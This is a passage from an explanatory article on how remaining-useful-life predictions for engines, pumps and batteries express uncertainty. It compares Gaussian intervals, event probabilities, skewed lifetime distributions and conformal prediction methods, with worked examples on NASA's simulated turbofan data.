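### From an interval to an event probability

The same two numbers give the probability of failure within any period. For 30 cycles, the standardized value is (30 − 60) / 20 = −1.5. The NIST table gives an area of 0.433 between 0 and 1.5, so the area below −1.5 is 0.5 − 0.433 = 0.067, which is a 6.7 percent chance of failure within 30 cycles. The same calculation gives 0.6 percent for 10 cycles, 2.3 percent for 20 and 15.9 percent for 40.

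A user who has only the printed interval could work backwards to the mean and standard deviation. The mean is the midpoint of 20.8 and 99.2, which is 60, and the standard deviation is the width, 78.4, divided by twice 1.96, which is 20. But the user would have to know that the developer used a bell curve and how to use the table, which is a lot to expect of a mechanic starting a shift.

A single event probability doesn't determine the interval. An engine with a mean of 45 cycles and a standard deviation of 10 has a 6.7 percent chance of failing within 30 cycles, and its 95 percent interval is 25 to 65. An engine with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 40 has the same chance of failing within 30 cycles, but its interval is 12 to 168. Two event probabilities are enough if the distribution is Gaussian. For example, a 6.7 percent chance of failure within 30 cycles and a 50 percent chance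 within 60 imply a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20.

The interval gives a range for how long the engine might last, which matters to someone planning budgets or workshop capacity. The event probability is the chance that it will fail before the next service. Prognostic models differ in which of these they show the user.

Biggio and colleagues plot the predicted life as a dot with a shaded band of two standard deviations on each side. They tested their models on three simulated engines flown under realistic conditions. The bands narrowed as the engines approached failure, but late in life the bands stayed wider for an engine whose flights were shorter and lower than those in the training data. Both patterns help a planner, but the plot doesn't show the chance of failure before a given date.

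Biggio and colleagues converted each mean and standard deviation into a probability, but only to score the models. They calculated how much of each bell curve lay within 20 percent of the true remaining life. If the March engine really had 50 cycles left, this would be the share of its curve between 40 and 60 cycles, or 34 percent. Their best Gaussian-process method averaged 53 percent, against 48 percent for Monte Carlo dropout. The same formula could have given planners the risk of failure before the next service.

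Yang, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling*, begin with the risk of failure and derive the remaining life from it. Their method, which lets several organizations train a model without sharing their raw data, divides the future into short intervals. For each interval the model predicts a hazard, the probability that an engine still running at the start will fail before the end. Multiplying the chances of surviving each interval gives the probability that the engine is still running at any later time:

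S_j = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_j),

where h_j is the hazard in interval j. The probability of failure by the end of that interval is 1 − S_j, and the expected RUL is the sum of the interval lengths, each multiplied by its S_j.

Suppose an engine has hazards of 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent over the next four intervals of 10 cycles. The chances that it is still running at the end of each interval are 90, 67.5, 33.75 and 0 percent. The risk of failure within 20 cycles is 32.5 percent, and the expected RUL is 10 × (0.9 + 0.675 + 0.3375), or about 19 cycles. This RUL is a few cycles too low because the sum counts only completed intervals. Shorter intervals reduce the error. Both numbers come from one survival curve, so they can't be inconsistent in the way that predictions from separate models can.

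The method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it does assume that all engines share a baseline pattern of hazards over time and that an engine's sensor readings can only raise or lower the whole pattern.

A percentage next to an RUL may describe how the machine will fail rather than the risk that it fails by some date. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) combines the expected RUL with a probability for each type of failure. Each is the probability that a given fault will be the one that eventually stops the machine, so together they add up to 100 percent even if the machine has years left. A mechanic who saw "60 cycles left" beside "compressor fault, 90 percent" could easily mistake the diagnosis for an urgent warning.

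### Early failure and one-sided bounds

The two 2.5 percent risks outside the interval rarely matter equally. An engine that fails before cycle 21 may ground an aircraft. One that lasts beyond cycle 99 costs the airline some unused life at worst. A planner who mainly fears early failure can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5 percent on the early side:

μ − 1.645σ = 60 − 32.9 = 27.1 cycles.

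The engine then has a 95 percent chance of lasting at least 27 cycles, which is the lower end of the 90 percent interval. It has a 97.5 percent chance of lasting at least 21 cycles, the lower end of the 95 percent interval.

*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) calculates two-sided 95 percent intervals with a Gaussian process and suggests removing a compressor when the lower end crosses a safety threshold. This is more cautious than waiting for the predicted life to reach the threshold. At the moment of removal, the chance that the true remaining life is already below the threshold is 2.5 percent, though a planner might well take it to be 5. With a threshold of 10 cycles and a σ of 20, the rule calls for removal when the predicted life falls to 49 cycles, while a one-sided 95 percent bound would allow the compressor to run until the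 prediction reached 43. The extra six cycles of caution may be worthwhile, but the planner should know about them.

Sharma suggests setting the limit directly on the event probability, such as scheduling maintenance once there is a 5 percent chance that fewer than 10 cycles remain. In a test of maintenance decisions, however, Sharma didn't use σ and flagged engines whose predicted life was 30 cycles or less. This rule caught 24 of the 25 engines that needed maintenance, with three false alarms among the other 75. But an engine with a predicted life of 31 cycles counts as healthy under this rule, even though, with a σ of 8.4, its chance of failing within 30 cycles would be about 45 percent.

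Whether a bound or an event probability is more convenient depends on what the planner can change. If the next service is fixed at 30 cycles, the planner needs the risk up to that point, which is 6.7 percent. If the date is flexible and the airline has set a risk limit of 5 percent, the planner needs the bound, which is 27 cycles. Service at 30 cycles is therefore slightly too late for the 5 percent limit, and scheduling it three cycles earlier would meet that limit.

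A graph of the probability of failure by each future date provides both numbers. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) notes that practitioners are often interested in this whole curve, and draws a 95 percent credible interval around it because the model's parameters are uncertain. This interval is a range of probabilities, unlike "21 to 99", which is a range of cycles. In the example with two networks, the one that predicts 48 cycles gives a 13 percent chance of failure within 30 cycles, and the one that predicts 72 gives 0.4 percent. Their average is 6.7 percent, but a planner who sees only the average can't tell how far apart the two estimates are.

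## Why remaining useful life rarely follows a bell curve, and what the interval then misstates

A bell curve always puts some probability below zero, but remaining life can't be negative. This hardly matters for a machine with a long life ahead. The March engine's curve, with a mean of 60 cycles and a standard deviation of 20, puts only 0.13 percent of its probability below zero. The mismatch usually grows as the machine nears failure.

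Remaining life can be skewed even if total lifetimes follow a bell curve exactly. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025), a study of maintenance policies, simulates components whose total lifetimes have a mean of 225 and a standard deviation of 40. Suppose one is still running at age 225 and nothing else is known about it. Its survival rules out shorter lifetimes, so only the right half of the curve is left. Its remaining life is most likely to be close to zero, and longer values are progressively less likely. The mean remaining life is 32 and the standard deviation is 24. A symmetric 95 percent interval around that mean would run from −15 to 79, but the central 95 percent of remaining lives runs from 1 to 90.

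### How a failure threshold changes the shape

Sensor readings say more about a component than its age does, but they don't restore the bell curve. In 2013, two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, Sankararaman and Goebel, in *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?*, demonstrated this with an example in which almost everything favours a Gaussian result. A single number x describes the component's health, and at each time step it changes by a simple rule:

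x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + b.

The constants a and b are known exactly. Only the present health, x(0), is uncertain, and its distribution is Gaussian. The component fails when its health drops below a limit l. Applying the rule n times gives

x(n) = aⁿ·x(0) + b(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

For any fixed n, this is a constant times x(0) plus another constant, so the component's health at any given future time is also Gaussian. But RUL is the number of steps, r, until health reaches l. Finding it requires solving x(r) = l, where r appears both as an exponent and as the number of terms in the sum. RUL is therefore not a linear function of x(0). In this example it would have to be linear to be Gaussian, so RUL is not Gaussian.

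The solution is easiest to see when b is 0:

r = ln(x(0)/l) / (−ln a).

Because of the logarithm, an increase in present health adds less to the remaining life than an equal decrease takes away.

The size of the effect depends on the parameter values. *Uncertainty in Prognostics and Systems Health Management* (Sankararaman and Goebel, 2015) used the same rule with a present health of about 975 (standard deviation 50), a failure limit of about 50 and *a* between 0.990 and 0.993. With *a* at the midpoint of that range, a health of 975 gives 348 steps. A health 100 points lower gives 335, and one 100 points higher gives 359. Those are differences of 13 and 11 steps, an asymmetry too small for a planner to notice. The 2013 proof rules out an exact bell curve, but it doesn't show that the error from assuming one is large.

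Uncertainty about the rate of wear matters much more. With a health of 975, the remaining life is 348 steps if a is 0.9915. It falls by 52 steps if a is 0.990 and rises by 75 if a is 0.993. Sankararaman and Goebel attributed about 92 percent of the variance in RUL to a and 2.5 percent to present health. They drew 5,000 random combinations of the inputs, and the resulting distribution of RUL matched none of the standard curves.

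The same thing happens whenever a lifetime is a distance divided by a speed. Suppose a part can take 100 more units of wear and wears at 2 units per cycle, give or take 0.8. It lasts 50 cycles at the expected rate, 36 at the faster rate and 83 at the slower one. *Comprehensive Description of Uncertainty in Measurement for Representation and Propagation* (2026) gives an extreme example, the ratio of two Gaussian quantities that both have a mean of zero. This ratio has no mean or standard deviation, so no bell curve can approximate it. Wear rates don't average zero, so RUL is rarely this extreme, but some very long lives are possible when the rate might be close to zero.

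Many monitoring systems estimate health with a Kalman filter, which updates a Gaussian estimate of a machine's condition after every measurement. In *Uncertainty Representation and Interpretation in Model-based Prognostics Algorithms*, Celaya, Saxena and Goebel studied capacitors and power transistors. They showed that forecasts of the component's condition stay Gaussian, but found no reason to think that the time of failure would be Gaussian too. They also warned against using the filter's variance as the variance of RUL, because it measures uncertainty about the component's condition and does not directly measure uncertainty about the number of cycles left. Instead, they suggested drawing many possible present conditions from the filter's Gaussian estimate, running each one forward to the failure threshold, and making a histogram of the resulting lifetimes.

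Celaya and colleagues add that developers shouldn't tune an algorithm just to narrow its range of predicted lifetimes, because the range is meant to represent real uncertainty.

### A battery close to empty

The clearest numbers come from *Analytical Algorithms to Quantify the Uncertainty in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, in which Sankararaman, Daigle and colleagues calculated how long a simulated lithium-ion battery would run before its voltage fell below a set limit. They used bell curves for the battery's present charge and future load, cutting off the load's curve at both ends. The table shows their results in seconds for the smallest of three levels of uncertainty about the charge.

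| Time of prediction | 5 percent point | Median | 95 percent point | Distance below median | Distance above median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,065 | 5,045 | 6,459 | 980 | 1,414 |
| 4,000 | 589 | 1,045 | 1,605 | 456 | 560 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 45 | 478 | 39 | 433 |

At 4,000 seconds the distribution is nearly symmetric, so a developer who checked it then might reasonably choose a bell curve. At 5,000 seconds, the 95 percent point is 11 times as far from the median as the 5 percent point. A bell curve with the same 5 and 95 percent points would peak at 242 seconds and give the battery an 8 percent chance of running out within 45 seconds, whereas the true chance is 50 percent.

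Sankararaman and colleagues confirmed the method by random sampling, and the two sets of probabilities differed by less than about one percentage point. They stress the ends of the distribution because a well-designed system has a very low chance of failure, often one in a thousand or less, and a planner can calculate that risk only if the curve is accurate there.

The future load can also give the distribution several peaks. Sankararaman and Goebel show such a distribution for the power system of a drone flying under realistic random loads. A battery that might face either a gentle flight or a demanding one has two likely lifetimes, and values in between are unlikely.

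From cases like these, Sankararaman and Goebel concluded that assigning a Gaussian distribution to RUL is "erroneous". In their view, RUL depends entirely on the present condition, the future load, the model and the failure threshold, so developers should calculate its distribution from those rather than choose its shape. This is convincing for a battery with known equations, but a neural network trained on sensor data usually has no such equations, so its developer has to choose some form for the output.

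### What the probability refers to

Sankararaman and Goebel also argue that an RUL probability can mean two things. If a laboratory runs ten supposedly identical parts until they fail, their lifetimes vary, and "5 percent fail within 90 cycles" describes how often parts fail that early, which is the frequentist reading. A monitored part in service is a single object in one definite condition, which the analyst doesn't know exactly. A probability for its remaining life therefore expresses a degree of belief based on the available evidence. Sankararaman and Goebel consider this Bayesian reading the only suitable one for a monitored part, and say that variation between parts is then "spurious" and must not enter the calculation.

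The last point goes too far if it means ignoring what happened to similar machines. When the sensors can't tell a sound unit from a defective one, the share of defective units in the fleet is the best available evidence about the unit in question. Sankararaman and Goebel wrote in 2015 that users should read predictions from methods trained on many units like the results of laboratory tests. Their advice applies to most of the neural networks that researchers train on NASA's engine data.

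The difference matters little in practice to a mechanic, because a degree of belief is useful for planning only if it matches what happens over many predictions. Under the Bayesian reading, though, a better measurement can change the probability without anything happening to the machine. The prediction also depends on how the analyst expects people to use the machine, which Sankararaman and Goebel consider the most important source of uncertainty.

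### Wear that drifts toward a threshold

Knowing the true distribution in a particular case helps show what a bell curve gets wrong. Engineers often define failure as the first time wear crosses a threshold, such as the minimum tread depth of a tyre. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* warns that different thresholds applied to the same wear can produce lifetime distributions with "wildly different properties".

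A standard model, the Wiener process, adds an average amount of wear in each cycle plus a random Gaussian amount. Theorists still use it, as in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026). Although every ingredient is Gaussian, the time of the first crossing follows a skewed curve called the inverse Gaussian distribution. *A Joint Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming Approach* (2022), which plans maintenance for power systems, gives its two parameters:

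mean = D/v and shape = D²/s²,

where D is the wear left before the threshold, v is the average wear per cycle and s² is the variance of the wear per cycle. The standard deviation is the square root of mean³/shape.

If D is 100, v is 2 and s² is 50, the mean is 50 cycles, the shape is 200 and the standard deviation is 25. A developer who assumed a bell curve from the mean and standard deviation alone would get most of the details of the distribution wrong.

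| | Bell curve | Inverse Gaussian (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Central 95 percent interval | 1 to 99 cycles | 18 to 113 cycles |
| Chance of failure within 20 cycles | 11.5 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Most likely lifetime | 50 cycles | 35 cycles |
| Chance of failure before 50 cycles | 50 percent | 59 percent |
| Lifetime that 95 percent of units exceed | 8.9 cycles | 20.6 cycles |
| Chance of lasting more than 99 cycles | 2.5 percent | 4.8 percent |

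The interval from 1 to 99 cycles nevertheless contains the true lifetime 95.2 percent of the time, almost exactly the stated 95 percent. This is because too few lifetimes fall below the interval and too many fall above it, and the two errors nearly cancel. Practically no unit fails before the first cycle is over, so practically all the misses are units that last longer than 99 cycles.

Here the bell curve leads to servicing the part too early. A planner with a 5 percent risk limit would service it after 8 cycles, although it could safely have run until cycle 20. This wastes more than half of the usable time but doesn't ground an aircraft.

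The error depends on how far away the threshold is. With the same kind of wear, the results at three distances are as follows.

| Wear left | Mean life | Standard deviation | Bell-curve interval | True interval | Bell-curve probability below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 79 | 345 to 655 | 363 to 672 | about 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 1 to 99 | 18 to 113 | 2.3 percent |
| 10 | 5 | 7.9 | −10 to 20 | 0.4 to 27 | 26 percent |

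With 500 cycles to go, the two intervals differ by less than 20 cycles at each end, which would matter to few planners. With 5 cycles to go, the bell curve puts a quarter of its probability on failure times that have already passed. The battery behaved similarly, and in both cases the bell curve is least accurate near failure, when the user most needs it.

The inverse Gaussian is itself an assumption. In this example, the random part of the wear is so large that total wear would decrease in about 39 percent of cycles. Although a noisy health signal can decrease, a crack can't shrink, and according to *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, analysts usually assume wear never decreases.

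### Two ways to fail

A bell curve is more dangerous when a fleet contains two kinds of unit. Suppose 90 percent of pumps last about 80 cycles, with a standard deviation of 10. The other 10 percent have a manufacturing defect that the sensors don't detect and last about 15 cycles, with a standard deviation of 5. For a new pump, the mean is 73.5 cycles and the standard deviation is 21.7. The bell-curve interval therefore runs from 31 to 116 cycles.

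A mechanic would take this to mean a 2.5 percent chance of failure within 31 cycles. The true chance is 10 percent, because nearly every defective pump fails by then. The error is larger for shorter periods. The bell curve gives a 0.7 percent chance of failure within 20 cycles, but the true chance is 8.4 percent, 12 times as high. Only about 1 pump in 7,000 lasts longer than 116 cycles, though the interval implies 1 in 40.

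The displayed value can also be a lifetime that almost no unit has. If half the pumps were defective, the mean would be 47.5 cycles. A pump would have only a 0.6 percent chance of failing within 10 cycles of that value, because good pumps last much longer and defective ones fail much sooner. A bell curve would imply a chance of nearly one in four.

*Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* gives theoretical estimates of how much error results from using the wrong model, but it assumes a single kind of wear throughout a machine's life. It notes that abrupt changes would require an extension.

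### Which errors a coverage check finds

A coverage check finds some of these errors and misses others.

| What the interval wrongly suggests | Example | Does the coverage check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine may have a negative remaining life | 5 cycles left, interval −10 to 20 | No, but anyone can see it in the interval |
| The risk of early failure is 2.5 percent | Drifting wear: true risk about 0. Two kinds of pump: 10 percent | Not for drifting wear (95.2 percent coverage), but yes for the pumps (90 percent) |
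| The value in the middle is the most likely | Half the pumps defective, displayed value 47.5 | Only indirectly, because coverage is almost 100 percent |
| Early and late misses are equally likely | Drifting wear: all misses late. Two kinds of pump: nearly all early | Only if the tester counts early and late misses separately |

Counting early and late misses separately takes no extra effort. In 1,000 cases, a correct 95 percent interval should have about 25 early misses and 25 late ones. The bell-curve interval would have no early misses and 48 late ones for drifting wear, and 100 early misses and practically no late ones for the pumps. For drifting wear, the total of 48 is close to the expected 50, so the problem shows only in the separate counts.

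Such a check needs many failures, and well-maintained machines rarely fail. With 20 test units, the faulty interval for the pumps would miss about 2, but even a correct interval misses two or more about a quarter of the time. With 100 units, the faulty interval would miss about 10. A correct one misses 10 or more in less than 3 percent of such tests, so the tester would have good reason to suspect the interval.

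Coverage is also only an average, as it is for prediction sets. The shape of the distribution can change sharply near failure, so testers should check coverage separately for machines with little life left.

### When a bell curve is close enough

The main argument for the bell curve is that it is easy to calculate with. Sankararaman and Goebel also describe a case where it is exact: if every uncertain input is Gaussian and RUL is a weighted sum of those inputs, RUL is Gaussian too. For example, if a part loses exactly the same amount of health in each cycle and its present health is Gaussian, its remaining life is also Gaussian, apart from the impossible values below zero.

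A bell curve can also be a good approximation, because nearly any smooth relation looks like a straight line over a narrow enough range. Sankararaman and Goebel, in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation in Prognosis*, describe methods that replace the true relation with a line, which makes the output Gaussian again. The best of these methods use a new line for each probability they calculate, so the approximation is good near the lifetime in question. The resulting distribution can be skewed, as it was for the battery.

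Calling every Gaussian interval "erroneous" is therefore too strong in practice. A bell curve is defensible for a part with a long life ahead, a single way of failing and a well-known rate of wear. A standard deviation more than about half the mean is a warning sign, since the lower end of a 95 percent interval is then below zero or close to it. But a smaller standard deviation does not prove that the interval is safe. The pumps' mean is more than three times their standard deviation, and their interval is the most dangerous of the examples here.

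### Better descriptions of a lopsided lifetime

The smallest repair is to cut the bell curve off at zero and rescale the rest. This removes negative lifetimes but barely improves the risk estimates. For the drifting wear with a mean of 50 cycles, the stated chance of failure within 20 cycles falls from 11.5 to 9.4 percent, which is still more than twice the true 4.3 percent.

Putting the bell curve around the logarithm of RUL, then converting the ends of the interval back into cycles, works much better. The resulting lognormal distribution can't go below zero and has a longer tail on the right. With the same mean and standard deviation as before, its 95 percent interval runs from 18 to 113 cycles and the chance of failure within 20 cycles is 4.4 percent, both almost exactly right. *Leaf It to Renewal* uses a lognormal for its RUL predictions, although the components' total lifetimes follow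 a bell curve. Sankararaman and Goebel note that a lognormal is exact when the inputs are lognormal and the logarithm of RUL is a weighted sum of their logarithms, which can happen when RUL is calculated by multiplying and dividing the inputs.

This repair backfires for the pumps because a lognormal curve has a short left tail, which suits gradual wear but understates the pumps' risk of early failure. A lognormal curve with the pumps' mean and standard deviation gives less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure within 20 cycles, when the true chance is about 1 in 12.

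Developers can also let the model learn how lopsided the distribution is. *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions* (2026) trains a neural network to set the distribution's shape for each case. The method can use either a two-piece Gaussian, which joins two half bell curves, of different widths, at the peak, or an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that can differ in length. In tests on artificial and real data, it gave better probabilistic forecasts than existing methods. However, both distributions have only one peak and extend below zero.

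With quantiles, the developer doesn't have to choose a curve. A model can predict the 2.5 and 97.5 percent points directly, or the developer can read them off a simulation, and conformal prediction can adjust the ends using past errors. For the pumps, the correct central 95 percent interval is 12 to 99 cycles, which includes the early failures that the bell curve left out. Only about 1 pump in 700 fails between cycles 30 and 50, but a user shown this interval would probably assume that a failure at cycle 40 was quite likely.

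In *Evaluating Prognostics Performance for Algorithms Incorporating Uncertainty Estimates*, NASA researchers Saxena, Celaya and colleagues write that people usually assume a standard form for the distribution, but that in the researchers' experience it hardly ever applies. When they tested their approach on 13 successive predictions of when a real battery would run down, bell curves fitted the predictions poorly, and in one case a few outliers pulled the mean away from the bulk of the distribution.

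Saxena and colleagues recommend a different display for each shape of distribution. For a bell curve, they suggest showing the mean with an error bar. For a lopsided distribution with one peak, they suggest a box plot, which shows the median and the middle half of the probability, with a dot for the mean so that viewers can see the skew. For a distribution made up of several bell curves, they suggest one error bar per curve, with thicker bars for the more probable curves. They advise against using more than three or four curves, because the extra peaks may not correspond to anything real.

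They also changed how they score predictions. One of their measures, the prognostic horizon, is how long before failure an algorithm's predictions first come close enough to the truth. Closeness originally depended on a single predicted value. Now a prediction counts as close enough only if a required share of its distribution lies within the tolerance, which for the battery was 1 percent, or about 32 seconds either way. The simplest required share is half. A few outliers can shift a mean a long way but have little effect on the share of the distribution within the tolerance.

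The pumps' median lifetime is 79 cycles and the middle half of their lifetimes runs from 70 to 86, so the box doesn't show the defective units. The scoring rule may not reveal them either. If a good pump lasts 80 cycles and the tolerance is 20 either way, 86 percent of the predicted probability falls inside, far more than the required half. Two error bars, a thick one around 80 cycles and a thin one around 15, would show both possibilities. For a mechanic, the prediction could read, "This pump has about a 10 percent chance of failing within 25 cycles. If it lasts longer than that, it will probably last between 60 and 100 cycles in total."

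## Intervals without an assumed distribution, and how often intervals hold on test data

A developer who doesn't know the shape of the distribution can set the width of an interval from the model's past errors. Split conformal prediction does this for any regression model, in much the same way as it builds prediction sets for fault classes.

### An interval from 19 errors

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier describe how to apply the method to RUL. The developer trains the model on one part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. Suppose the held-out part contains 19 engines whose failure times the airline knows. Subtracting the predicted life from the true life gives these errors, in cycles:

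−47, −33, −25, −19, −14, −11, −8, −5, −3, −1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 17, 22, 28.

A negative number means that the engine failed earlier than predicted. For a 90 percent interval, the developer then takes four steps.

1. Ignore the signs and sort the errors by size: 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 28, 33 and 47.
2. Add 1 to the number of errors and multiply by the target: 20 × 0.9 = 18. (If the result isn't a whole number, round it up.)
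3. Take the 18th smallest error, which is 33 cycles.
4. Put that distance on each side of the new prediction. For the March engine, with a predicted life of 60 cycles, the interval is 27 to 93.

If the new engine is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 33. This argument holds for any shape of distribution. Marques F. and Graziadei (2026), in *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction*, give a formal proof that also allows for ties.

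The same arithmetic gives the number of errors needed for a given coverage target. With 19 errors, a 95 percent interval has to use the largest one, 47, and runs from 13 to 107 cycles. A 99 percent interval needs at least 99 errors. With fewer, only an interval of unlimited length would guarantee that coverage.

The 90 percent is also an average over the possible sets of held-out engines. A different 19 would have given a different distance, and a set of 19 has about an 8 percent chance of producing intervals with a true coverage below 80 percent. With 999 errors, the true coverage would nearly always lie between 88 and 92 percent. Marques F. and Graziadei note that the exact distribution of this coverage is known, so developers can calculate how many held-out cases they need.

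### Letting the width vary

The basic method gives every engine the same margin of 33 cycles. If the model predicts only 10 cycles for a worn engine, the interval runs from −23 to 43. The developer can cut the interval off at zero without losing coverage, but the upper limit of 43 cycles may still be far too high for an engine so close to failure.

One solution is to train a second model to predict the size of the error. The developer divides each held-out error by its predicted size, ranks the results, and multiplies the chosen value by the predicted error size for the new engine. Engines that are harder to predict get wider intervals.

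Another is conformalized quantile regression, which starts with two models that predict the ends of the interval directly. Their training uses a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a true life y and a prediction ŷ, the penalty is

τ × (y − ŷ) if y is above ŷ, and (1 − τ) × (ŷ − y) otherwise.

With τ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 for a prediction 10 cycles too low and 9.5 for one 10 cycles too high. The model therefore learns to predict low values, and the total penalty is smallest when about 5 percent of true lives fall below the prediction. A model with τ at 0.95 gives the upper end of the interval.

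These quantiles can be badly wrong on new data. In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, Boruah (2026) predicted how much repeated stress different steels can withstand. Uncorrected intervals from quantile regression contained the true strength 76.5 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent.

The conformal step corrects the ends of the intervals using held-out cases. For each case, the developer measures the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the predicted interval, counting it as negative if the value lies inside. With 19 cases and a 90 percent target, the correction is again the 18th smallest of these numbers. A correction of 4 widens an interval of 30 to 95 cycles to 26 to 99, and a correction of −4 narrows it to 34 to 91. In Boruah's test, this step raised coverage to 92.0 percent.

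### Separate limits for early and late failures

The methods so far control the total number of misses but not which side of the interval they fall on. Of the 19 engines above, only one had an error larger than 33 cycles, and it failed early. No engine outlasted its prediction by more than 28 cycles. The interval of 27 to 93 therefore extends higher than it needs to, and the remaining risk is mostly early failure.

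A developer can avoid this by keeping the errors' signs and calibrating each end separately. With 19 errors and a 5 percent risk on each side, the ends come from the most extreme early and late errors, so the interval runs from 60 − 47 to 60 + 28, or 13 to 88 cycles. Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics*, used signed errors this way to predict the sizes of cloud droplets, partly because those quantities, like RUL, can't be negative.

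The two risks needn't be equal. Robinson (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals*, argued that an early failure threatens safety while a late one mostly costs money, and divided the total error rate α accordingly:

early share = α / (1 + r) and late share = αr / (1 + r).

With a 90 percent target, α is 10 percent. If r is 3, the developer accepts a 2.5 percent risk that the engine fails before the lower end and a 7.5 percent risk that it outlasts the upper end. Robinson applied these shares to conformalized quantile regression and corrected each end separately.

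Marques F. and Graziadei instead let the data determine how lopsided each interval should be. One model predicts the value μ, another predicts the typical size of the error σ, and a third uses the signed errors to learn a tilt γ. The interval is

μ − rσe^(−γ) to μ + rσe^γ,

where r is now the multiplier set by the conformal step. If μ is 60, σ is 10 and r is 2, an interval without tilt runs from 40 to 80 cycles, and one with a tilt of 0.4 runs from 47 to 90.

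They tested this skew-adaptive method on seven datasets, including house prices, bike rentals and the strength of concrete. With a 90 percent target, coverage ranged from 88.7 to 91.0 percent, and the intervals were on average 24 to 66 percent shorter than those from conformalized quantile regression. Symmetric intervals scaled by σ achieved most of that reduction, and adding the tilt shortened them by a further 3 to 18 percent. None of the datasets concerned RUL. A single r still controls only the total number of misses.

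### Why ageing machines strain the guarantee

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means the order of the cases carries no information. If someone shuffled the 19 held-out engines together with the new one, no one should be able to tell from the data which was new.

Data from machines that wear out fit this assumption poorly in several ways. Consecutive records from one engine are nearly identical, so 2,000 records from ten engines contain much less information than one record from each of 2,000 engines. Prediction errors also change as an engine ages, so errors on healthy engines are a poor guide to errors on worn ones. And an airline can calculate errors only for engines that have already failed, which leaves out the long-lived engines still in service. Robinson acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately for engines, and advises judging coverage by tests on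 held-out engines instead of treating the guarantee as exact.

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier gave more weight to held-out records from a similar point in an engine's life. The weight was 0.99 raised to the difference in cycles, so a record 50 cycles away counted about 61 percent as much as one from the same cycle. This weighting makes the comparison fairer, but the guarantee is weaker than for exchangeable data.

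### From held-out errors to the probability of failure

Held-out errors can also be used to estimate the probability of failure within 30 cycles. Adding each of the 19 signed errors to the predicted 60 cycles gives 19 possible lifetimes, from 13 to 88 cycles. Two of them, 13 and 27, are within 30 cycles. Because the new engine counts as the 20th case and its outcome is still unknown, the probability is between 2 in 20 and 3 in 20, or 10 to 15 percent. The bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 gave 6.7 percent.

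*Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) uses a general version of this idea, called a conformal predictive system, to calculate the probability that a quantity exceeds any threshold. The method is available in a free Python package, Calibrated Explanations, which has two modes, described in its documentation under *Probabilistic and interval regression*. A user who wants an interval chooses two percentiles, such as the 5th and the 95th, and a user who wants a probability enters a threshold, such as 30 cycles. Both modes use the same calibrated model, so a planner who needs to look 50 cycles ahead can change the threshold without training a new classifier.

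According to Calibrated Explanations' *Calibrated interval semantics*, the package also calibrates these event probabilities with a method called Venn-Abers. The method fits a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies and never falls as the score rises. It does this twice, once as if the new engine will fail within the window and once as if it won't. The two results form a range, which is wide when few held-out cases resemble the new one. If the range is 10 to 16 percent, the package combines the ends into one estimate:

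p = p_high / (1 − p_low + p_high) = 0.16 / 1.06, or about 15 percent.

A user could then see "15 percent (10 to 16)" next to "13 to 88 cycles". A mechanic might need a label to tell the range of probabilities in brackets from the range of lifetimes. The documentation also states the guarantees for intervals and event probabilities separately, and lists changes in operating conditions among the cases where neither guarantee applies.

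### NASA's simulated engines and the 125-cycle cap

Researchers usually test RUL intervals on data from C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation). NASA researchers used this program to simulate large turbofan engines that start healthy, develop a fault and eventually fail. The data contain 21 noisy sensor readings and three operating settings for each cycle. The training data follow each engine until it fails, while the test data stop earlier, and a separate file lists how many cycles each test engine had left.

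The four datasets, FD001 to FD004, differ in whether the engines fly under one operating condition or six, and in whether the fault is always in the high-pressure compressor or sometimes in the fan.

Developers rarely train on the true remaining life throughout. A new engine's sensors show no wear, so a model can't tell whether it has 200 cycles left or 250. The custom is to cap the value at 125:

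RUL = min(125, F − t),

where F − t is the true remaining life. Robinson, Sharma and Javanmardi and Hüllermeier all used this cap.

The cap changes the meaning of an interval's upper end only when that end is at 125 cycles. Suppose an engine has 200 cycles left and the software shows "95 to 125 cycles". A planner would conclude that the engine will almost certainly need service within 125 cycles. But in the training data 125 means "125 or more", and a test that also caps the true value would count this interval as correct. "At least 95 cycles" would be a more accurate display, because capping doesn't change whether an engine has at least 95 cycles left.

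Robinson gives average interval widths both in cycles and as a share of the range of true values. Dividing the first by the second gives a range of about 119 cycles, which suggests that the test values were capped too. If so, the coverage figures include healthy engines that all have the same true value of 125, which are easy to cover.

### Results on test engines

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier applied five conformal methods to a neural network and to gradient-boosted decision trees. They held out 10 percent of the training data for calibration, keeping all records from an engine together, and repeated the test with 15 random splits. The methods that weighted records by time had the best average coverage, and conformalized quantile regression had the narrowest intervals. Scaling intervals by predicted error size often helped, especially where operating conditions varied. With 100 training engines,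 though, the calibration set has only about ten, so a few unusual engines could noticeably shift the calibration.

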